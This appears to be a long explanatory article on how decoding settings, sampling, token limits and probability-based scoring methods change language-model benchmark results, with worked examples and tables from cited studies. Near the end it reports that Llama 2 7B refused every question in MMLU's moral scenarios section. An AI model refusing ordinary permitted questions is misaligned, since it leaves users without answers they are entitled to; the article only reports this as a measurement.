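Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* samples pass@k. If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, pass@k for one question is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.3 and ten samples, it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In a majority vote, the most common answer wins even if it has less than half the votes. Nitrogen can win a small vote by luck, but its chance of winning is about 1% with 100 samples.

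A high pass@k matters if somebody can pick out the right answer, for example by running tests on a program, or if one success is enough to do harm. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-7B, a small model, reached 97.7% on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K when the researchers kept the best of 256 answers. But pass@k is poor evidence of knowledge when answers are easy to guess. Ten blind guesses among four options have a 94% chance of including the right one.

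Models with the same average score can also differ in how their successes are spread across questions. Suppose one model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, while another has a 50% chance on every question. Both average 50%. With four samples per question, the first model succeeds at least once on 50% of questions and all four times on the same 50%. The second succeeds at least once on about 94% of questions and all four times on about 6%.

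To estimate pass@k, an evaluator can draw *n* samples per question, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* would all be wrong. Drawing only *k* samples makes the estimate noisy, because each question then counts as either 0 or 1. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes three repeats of such a test, each with eight answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, the average score stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%. Pass@8 ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%.

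### Repetition in older models

Greedy decoding seems a natural choice for a test because it removes the random draw. Its best-known weakness is repetition in longer text. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Repetitive texts |
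|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, *b* = 16 | 28.94% |
| Top-k with *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p with *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.22% |

Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model would repeat it again, and greedy decoding can't escape such a loop. Searching for more probable text doesn't solve the problem. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reviews work on the "beam search curse", in which a larger beam width *b* produces worse text.

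Text sampled without truncation repeated itself about as rarely as human writing, but it often made no sense. One passage about stranded whales included a made-up species of bird called the "umidauda". Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each have a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that the model regularly samples one, and the odd word then becomes part of the input for every later token.

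These results come from an old model continuing web pages. They apply more directly to long answers than to one-word answers, which are too short to loop. An evaluator who sees a loop in a long answer could mistake a decoding problem for a lack of ability.

### Greedy and sampled benchmark scores

On benchmarks with definite answers, models from 2023 and 2024 usually did better with greedy decoding. Song and colleagues compared one greedy answer per question with 16 to 128 samples at temperature 1, without truncation. Some of their results follow, from benchmarks including HumanEval (a set of programming tasks), MMLU-Redux (a corrected part of MMLU) and Arena-Hard (which compares a model's responses to difficult requests with those of a baseline model).

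| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Sampled, average | Gap between best and worst sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B | 23.7 | 16.1 | 3.1 |

The last two rows show that decoding settings can change a ranking. Qwen2-7B is slightly ahead with greedy decoding and behind with sampling. Multiple-choice scores changed least, probably because a model can write many different texts and still choose the same letter.

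The lack of truncation partly explains the size of the gaps. A single unlikely token can break a program, and top-p sampling would have removed most such tokens. The results therefore apply more to unrestricted sampling than to the settings most people use.

Greedy decoding can also make a model look more capable than it is. One GSM8K problem asks how many of ten karate classes a boy named Manny can miss, given that he paid $60 for them and his parents won't sign him up again if each class he attends ends up costing more than $10. The answer is four. Qwen2-7B got it right with greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. The greedy response calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted this 6 from 10, reaching the right number by mixing up dollars and classes. Song and colleagues count this as a success for greedy decoding, but the 11% success rate across the samples is the better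 guide to whether the model could solve the problem.

### Reasoning models

Makers of reasoning models often advise against greedy decoding. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) recommends temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes that range as the usual recommendation.

One reason is that models are getting stuck in loops again. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave AIME problems to open reasoning models at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 responses per problem at each. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.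 OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Harder problems made loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues trace part of this looping to steps that a model finds hard to learn. Suppose that in the training text, the writer makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps makes progress, it gives each of them a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14, and gives the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, which returns the model to nearly the same situation, so it picks the restatement again. A higher temperature makes the other steps more likely to be picked. It largely removed the loops, but the smaller models still wrote longer responses than their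 teacher, so it did not fix what they had failed to learn.

Greedy decoding does less damage in some other tests. *EVALOOOP* (2025) had 13 models turn programs into descriptions and back until they made an error. The models averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, though a limit of 1,024 tokens left little room for long loops. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects. Pro and Flash did about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, while the smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. With greedy decoding, however, Flash Lite's reasoning grew to about 63,000 tokens per object.

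*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 15 percentage points, and changing *p* moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation between runs. The researchers recommend tuning both settings for each model. An evaluator who does this needs separate questions for tuning, because the temperature that scored best out of 11 on a 30-question test would do so partly by luck.

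Above a temperature of 1, the truncation rule can determine whether a model produces usable text. Roush and colleagues found that top-p, with *p* = 0.9 and temperature applied first, typically kept 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. A newer rule, top-nσ, keeps every token whose logit is within *n* standard deviations of the highest. Changing the temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens.

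The researchers then asked Qwen3.5-9B to fix 100 problems in real software. At temperature 1, it fixed 33 to 37 of them, depending on the sampling rule. At temperature 2, it fixed 51 with top-nσ and none with top-p. An evaluator who saw only the top-p result at temperature 2 might conclude that the model can't program.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make a test repeatable, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. This is partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

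Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained in September 2025 why the order changes between runs. Their post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rejects the common view that the main cause is processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The differences instead arise as follows:

1. A server processes requests in groups called batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server.
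2. The software arranges its additions differently for different batch sizes, so the model's logits differ slightly.
3. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the slight difference can reverse their order.
4. The model continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may diverge.

In the invented example, oxygen leads nitrogen by too much for rounding to change which one is chosen. A chain of thought with thousands of tokens has many more chances for a near-tie, where rounding could change the choice.

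*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of this work by the software company Morph, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size made all the outputs match, with an overhead of about 34%. Outputs with different wording can still receive the same score, since many of the 80 texts could contain the same answer. In the 3DCodeBench experiment, the final outputs at temperature 0 were nearly identical between runs, although the reasoning varied.

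Hardware can also affect accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points between clusters. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and judging by how much this kind of model varies between runs, five averages of ten runs each would span roughly 4 to 6 points by chance. The hardware may therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

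### Answers that hit the token limit

An evaluator also sets a maximum number of tokens, and the software stops the model at that limit even if it has not yet answered. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed how developers had tested their models on the 2024 AIME and found that most had allowed 32,768 tokens, but some had allowed about 3,000. When the researchers lowered the limit for three models, accuracy fell.

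A response can hit the length limit because the problem needs more work or because the model is stuck in a loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes loops under greedy decoding that continue until the limit stops them. Raising the limit helps with long solutions but only lengthens loops, so the evaluator has to read some of the unfinished responses to find out why they hit the limit.

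Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and runs out of tokens on another 15. Counting the unfinished responses as wrong gives a score of 60%. Leaving them out gives 71%, which is probably too generous, because the questions that produce long responses tend to be hard. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when the model had finished them. The 60% is a fair measure of how well the model answers within the limit. To measure what it can do with more tokens, the evaluator should rerun the 15 questions with a higher limit.

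Unfinished responses can also produce false answers if the extraction software falls back on the last capital letter and finds one in the middle of the reasoning. It is safer to check whether the model stopped by itself before extracting an answer.

### Being right every time

Most benchmarks report what a model typically does or what it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are consistently right about things that people find easy. In one task, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest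 Questions*).

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five solved every prompt family at least once in four attempts. When they had to be right across repeats and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

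Much of the drop from about 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If four independent attempts each had a 97% chance of success, all four would succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is therefore not a sign that variants are especially difficult for these models, but it does show how a small error rate adds up for someone who needs several right answers in a row.

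The benchmark overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because it includes an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text, so generating more tokens alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

### Settings to report

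The right settings depend on the claim. An evaluator who wants to describe what users get should copy the settings of the product they use, and one who wants to know what a model can reach should try several. In both cases, readers need to know:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting
- the full prompt, including the template that marks the user's turn
- the decoding rule, with its temperature, *k* or *p*, any penalty for repetition, and the order in which the software applies them
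- the token limit, how many responses reached it and how the evaluator scored them
- the number of samples per question
- whether the score is an average, pass@k, a majority vote or the share of questions with every sample right
- how much the score varied between runs
- the software and hardware that ran the model

A report can give several of these details in one line. The leaderboard for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, lists a temperature of 0.7, a *p* of 0.95 and an average over five runs, with an exception for OpenAI's o1 models.

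More samples can't make up for an unsuitable setting. Averaging removes random error but not the systematic shifts that Jo and Wilson describe.

### Choosing the number of samples

For an average score, the number of samples depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If the score's standard deviation between runs is *s*, the average of *m* runs has a standard error of *s*/√*m*. When two models vary equally, a difference of *d* between their averages is twice its standard error if

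*m* = 8*s*²/*d*²

In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Detecting a 3-point difference from a similar model would take 21 runs of each. Ten runs, the minimum the researchers recommend for small benchmarks, would detect a difference of about 4.3 points. Many of the improvements developers had reported for such models were within the range of variation across repeated runs of the original model.

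Extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other problems of the same kind, the choice of these 30 adds more uncertainty. For the same model, the total standard error is about 8.3 points with one run and 6.9 with ten. Without more problems, it can't fall below 6.7, however many runs the evaluator adds.

For pass@k, the evaluator should draw well over *k* samples per question and use the formula given earlier. Showing that a model is consistent takes the most samples, because rare failures are easy to miss. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through ten samples without an error. The evaluator needs about 300 samples without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

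## Using token probabilities to score answers

Estimating how often a model gives an uncommon answer can take hundreds of samples. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of each answer without having the model write anything. Researchers sometimes compare the probabilities of whole sentences to test a model's grammar. For questions with a fixed set of options, evaluators use either letter scoring or cloze scoring.

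### Letter scoring and cloze scoring

In letter scoring, the model receives the question and its lettered options, followed by "Answer:". Software then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) applies softmax to the logits of the four letters alone, so their probabilities add up to 1. In the first atmosphere example, the model gave B 0.60, A 0.30, C 0.04 and D 0.02. Rescaling these to add up to 1 raises B to 0.625 and leaves the order unchanged.

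In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the answer options. Software adds each option separately after "Answer:" and sums the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Cloze scoring doesn't work for options such as "none of the above", because the model is never given the options together.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, traces the cloze format to OpenAI's work on GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, and it did much better when answers were scored as continuations than when it had to name a letter.

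### Three ways to compare the options

Cloze scoring needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths and frequencies. The table below uses invented log-probabilities for answers to the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" The neutral prompt is "Answer:" with no question before it.

| Answer | Tokens | Sum, after the question | Sum, after the neutral prompt | Mean per token | Gain |
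|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | **−1.2** | −4.0 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Nitrogen (correct) | 1 | −1.6 | −6.0 | −1.6 | **4.4** |
| Carbon dioxide | 2 | −2.3 | −5.5 | **−1.15** | 3.2 |
| Argon | 2 | −6.0 | −9.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |

For an answer *a* with *n* tokens, a question *q* and a neutral prompt *u*, the three scores are:

- sum = log P(*a* | *q*)
- mean per token = log P(*a* | *q*) / *n*
- gain = log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*a* | *u*)

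Each rule gives a different answer here. The sum favours oxygen. It tends to favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by at most 1.

Taking the mean log-probability per token corrects for an answer's length, but it can overcorrect. Once a model has produced "carbon", "dioxide" is easy to predict. If the two tokens have log-probabilities of −2.25 and −0.05, the second adds almost no information but raises the mean to −1.15, and carbon dioxide gets the highest score. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters, a common alternative, also selects carbon dioxide.

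The gain measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer. "Oxygen" is a fairly likely word after "Answer:" even without a question, and the question makes it only about 16 times as likely. The question makes "nitrogen" about 81 times as likely, so nitrogen has the highest gain. But the gain can overrate rare answers. It ranks argon above oxygen, even though the model gives argon a probability of only 0.0025.

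An evaluator who tries all three rules and reports the best result could therefore mark this item right without any change in the model.

### Wordings that compete for probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual argument for the gain. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many ways of giving the same answer, while a benchmark lists only one of them. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than the wrong option "puddle". GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

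In the atmosphere example, the four options have probabilities of about 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.61. The other 0.39 is spread over strings such as "N₂", "mostly nitrogen" and "I don't know". If "N₂" and "mostly nitrogen" have a combined probability above 0.10, the model gives nitrogen a higher total probability than the single word "oxygen", even though scoring by the sum selects oxygen.

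Holtzman and colleagues compared the three rules on 16 test sets. The gain was best or tied for best on most of them at every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but some of the exceptions were large. These are accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Benchmark | Sum | Mean per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
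| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The researchers suggest that HellaSwag is an exception because many of its wrong options sound strange on their own. The gain largely cancels out how natural an option sounds, which is useful evidence on this benchmark.

To test the explanation, they rewrote COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, so that the options came first and the model scored the same text after each. For example, "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". Because the scored text is always the same, different wordings of an answer can't compete for probability. In the original form, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability. In the flipped form, it gave "the bar closed" a log-probability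 of about −12 after either option.

That example fits the explanation well, but the overall scores support it less clearly. If competition had been lowering the plain sum's accuracy, flipping the questions should have raised it. Accuracy rose for only four of the eight model sizes, and it fell slightly for the two largest.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can't matter. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, so unlisted strings share 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. Competition therefore can't change the choice if

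1 − (total probability of the options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the second)

The atmosphere example fails this test, because 0.39 is well above the gap of 0.10 between oxygen and nitrogen.

Including the options in the prompt moves probability onto the listed wordings. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions by models trained to follow instructions. But including the options substantially lowered accuracy for two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3. For models whose accuracy improved with the options, switching to the gain generally lowered it. The gain is therefore mainly useful for models that do better without the options in the prompt.

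### How OLMES fixes the choices

Developers have often reported scores from different methods under the same benchmark name. On a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring, Llama 3 8B got 60.2% on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, and Llama 2 13B got 59.4%. Meta, which made both models, used letter scoring and reported 78.6% and 67.6%. Llama 3 8B led by 0.8 points with cloze scoring and by 11 points with letter scoring.

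OLMES sets the prompt wording, five solved examples and a normalisation rule for each of ten benchmarks. Gu and colleagues chose the rules after comparing them on 15 base models.

| Rule for cloze scoring | Benchmarks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over "Answer:" | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | The options often contain unusual words |
| Mean per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQA | It scored best or close to best, and needs no second calculation |
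| Plain sum | BoolQ, WinoGrande | BoolQ's options are "yes" and "no", and WinoGrande scores the same text after different beginnings |

On every benchmark, scores under the chosen rule were on average within about one point of scores under each model's best rule. The choice of rule therefore matters less than using the same one for every model.

The standard also requires both letter and cloze scoring for every model and keeps the higher score. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models did little better than chance with letters but clearly beat chance with cloze scoring. In contrast, Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring. The same pattern can appear within one training run. A version of OLMo 7B, an open model, stayed at chance on MMLU with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score was informative before then.

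Keeping the higher of the cloze and letter scores lets evaluators track a model from early training onwards, but it can lead them to compare scores that measure different abilities. OLMo 7B scored 46.4% on ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring, and its successor scored 66.9% with letters. Some of that 20-point gain may come from learning to compare lettered options rather than learning more science. Reporting both scores for both models would help separate the two.

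### Progress that accuracy misses

A wrong answer counts as zero whether the right one was a close second or practically impossible. Probabilities distinguish the two. A common measure is bits per byte, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as the loss on a benchmark:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (length of the answer in bytes)

Lower bits per byte is better. In the example, "Nitrogen" has eight bytes and a natural log-probability of −1.6, or −2.31 in base 2, which gives 0.29 bits per byte. If more training raises the log-probability to −1.3, bits per byte falls to 0.23. As long as oxygen stays at −1.2, it still has the higher summed log-probability, so accuracy remains at zero.

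Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether this extra detail helps developers make decisions. A developer choosing between two sets of training data may train a small model on each and hope that the data that produces the better small model will also produce the better full-size one. The researchers used models trained on 25 datasets and checked how often two models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as the corresponding models with 1 billion. They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the largest difference between any two models' scores by the ordinary variation in one model's score near the end of training, both measured relative to the average score.

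| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same order at both sizes, usual score | Same order at both sizes, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Bits per byte ordered models more consistently than the usual score on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. The improvement was largest in mathematics and programming, where small models solve so few problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. On GSM8K, the usual score was slightly worse than chance at predicting the order.

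However, the comparison shows only that a small model's bits per byte predicts a larger model's bits per byte, not that it predicts which larger model will solve more problems.

Token probabilities can also make a grader's scores more fine-grained. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, based on their titles and abstracts. If the model gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is 3.4. These averages correlated slightly better with expert ratings than the model's single scores. Asking the model to state a percentage for each score made the correlation substantially worse. The test was indirect, because the experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the study used the average for each university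 department instead.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Developers would like to predict how a large model will do before paying to train it. Loss, the average surprisal per token on ordinary text, falls smoothly as training compute (the amount of calculation) grows. Benchmark accuracy is harder to predict, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where the predictability disappears. Software turns a log-probability into accuracy in three steps:

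1. It converts the log-probability of the right option into a probability.
2. It divides by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. It gives 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score followed training compute within a family of models. With log-probability as the score, about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75. Only about 40% did after the second step, and the third step reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

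Accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, the model is correct when three wrong options have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6. Suppose three models of increasing size give nitrogen, the right answer, probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and give oxygen, a wrong answer, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.25. The probability of nitrogen rises with size, but the second model answers wrongly while the other two answer correctly. To predict accuracy, a developer also has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right option.

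Many forecasts nevertheless use compute to predict loss, or the log-probability of the right answers, and then convert that prediction into accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that a straight line, after a suitable transformation, closely fitted the relationship between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

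Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried leaving out the intermediate step. Their formula is

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is accuracy, corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The researchers fitted it to smaller models and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0% of the true accuracy on average, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for two methods that first predicted log-probabilities.

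Log-probabilities tracked accuracy very closely across the models the researchers had already trained (*R*² above 0.95), so the second stage alone was not the weak point. The researchers think that small errors in predicting the log-probability grew when the formula converted it into accuracy. The 2.0% may also understate the direct method's error. A separate breakdown covering all 12 benchmarks gives it an average error of 4.7%, with the largest errors in mathematics and programming.

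Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy on whole benchmarks for models trained with one recipe, while Schaeffer and colleagues measured individual questions in several families of models. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that shifts in probability among wrong options don't average out. Accuracy over a thousand questions can rise smoothly even if many individual answers switch between right and wrong. Lourie and colleagues' warning still applies to a developer who changes the recipe.

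Direct prediction also needs small models that score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. For models that score zero, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints that turn a benchmark into a series of gradually easier versions. Predicting accuracy from both compute and the amount of help gave a median error of 4.3 percentage points for the largest models, compared with 21 points for a formula based on compute alone. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy from a language model's earlier benchmark scores and the probability it gives each token in a held-out text, rather than the average probability.

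There is better reason to use token probabilities for comparing small models than for forecasting the accuracy of large ones. A developer with several small models that score above chance can predict large models' accuracy directly.

### When the first token and the written answer differ

Letter scoring assumes that the model's next token will be an answer letter, but a chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or "The". Suppose the four letters together have a probability of only 0.03, with 0.012 for A and 0.009 for B. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. These values look reasonable, even though the model would rarely begin its response with any of the four letters.

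*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in six chat models from 2023. It compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its written answer. The table gives results for MMLU when the prompt included the instruction to "only give a single letter".

| Model | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Questions with different choices |
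|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 9.0% |

Average scores can be similar even when many of the individual answers differ. Mistral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but the choices differ on a tenth of the questions. On questions about public opinion, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model refused to answer and letter scoring still assigned it an opinion.

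The prompt could also affect token probabilities and written answers differently. When the opinion prompt included a sample answer of "C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time under letter-probability scoring, but its written answers were spread more evenly.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found a larger gap in Gemma 7B. The model scored 50.8% on MMLU when graded on its written answers and 30.2% when graded on its first-token probabilities, and the two methods gave different choices on 56.8% of questions. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. Reading the probabilities where the letter actually appeared made them somewhat more robust, but written answers were still more consistent when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors. Mistral 7B, which usually began with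 a letter, was about equally consistent under both methods.

The exact figures in both studies are mainly of historical interest, since the studies used small models and the mismatch shrank with size in the Llama 2 family. Newer models are still worth checking. An evaluator can add up the probabilities of the letters before rescaling them, and compare letter scores with written answers on a sample of questions.

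Token probabilities can differ from written answers even when the probabilities aren't wrong. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, so its written answers scored zero there. Its letter probabilities may still have reflected some knowledge of the subject, but they don't predict what a user would get. Cloze scores can be equally far from written answers. In the earlier test on MATH, their agreement was only 0.07.

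### The probability of an answer after reasoning

With a reasoning model, the mismatch is a matter of definition. Many different chains of thought *c* can lead to an answer *a*, so the probability that the model ends up giving it is a sum over all of them:

P(*a* | *q*) = Σ P(*c* | *q*) P(*a* | *q*, *c*), summed over every chain *c*

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular chain, and the second is the probability of the answer after that chain. Suppose that 70% of a model's chains give the composition of air correctly, and the probability of "nitrogen" after these chains is 0.98. The other 30% mix up the gases, and the probability of "nitrogen" after them is 0.05. The overall probability of "nitrogen" is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.05, or about 0.70.

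An evaluator who reads the letter probabilities straight after the question gets P(*a* | *q*, no reasoning), which might be 0.35 for the same model. This probability is the second factor for an empty chain, which a reasoning model would rarely write on its own. The 0.35 is a fair measure of how well the model does when forced to respond at once, but it does not estimate the 0.70.

Reading the probability after one chain doesn't work either. By then the model has usually written its conclusion, so the final token mostly repeats it. In the example, the evaluator would see 0.98 or 0.05, depending on the chain, rather than a value near 0.70.

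An evaluator can't list every chain of thought the model could write, so they have to sample. They can count how often the final answer is "nitrogen", or average the probability of "nitrogen" at the end of each chain, which removes the randomness of the last step. With 100 chains, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for counting and 4.3 for averaging. Access to the final probabilities adds little because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which chains the model happens to write.

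### Whether a probability of 0.8 means 80%

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is necessary for treating a probability as a measure of confidence, but not for choosing the most probable option.

Base models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions because their training rewards them for giving accurate probabilities to the next token. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, does not necessarily reward accurate probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on part of MMLU matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

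Suppose a model gives its chosen letters an average probability of 0.97 but is right 85% of the time. Its probabilities overstate its accuracy by 12 percentage points. An evaluator can often lower the model's confidence without changing its choices by applying a temperature above 1, tuned on separate questions with known answers.

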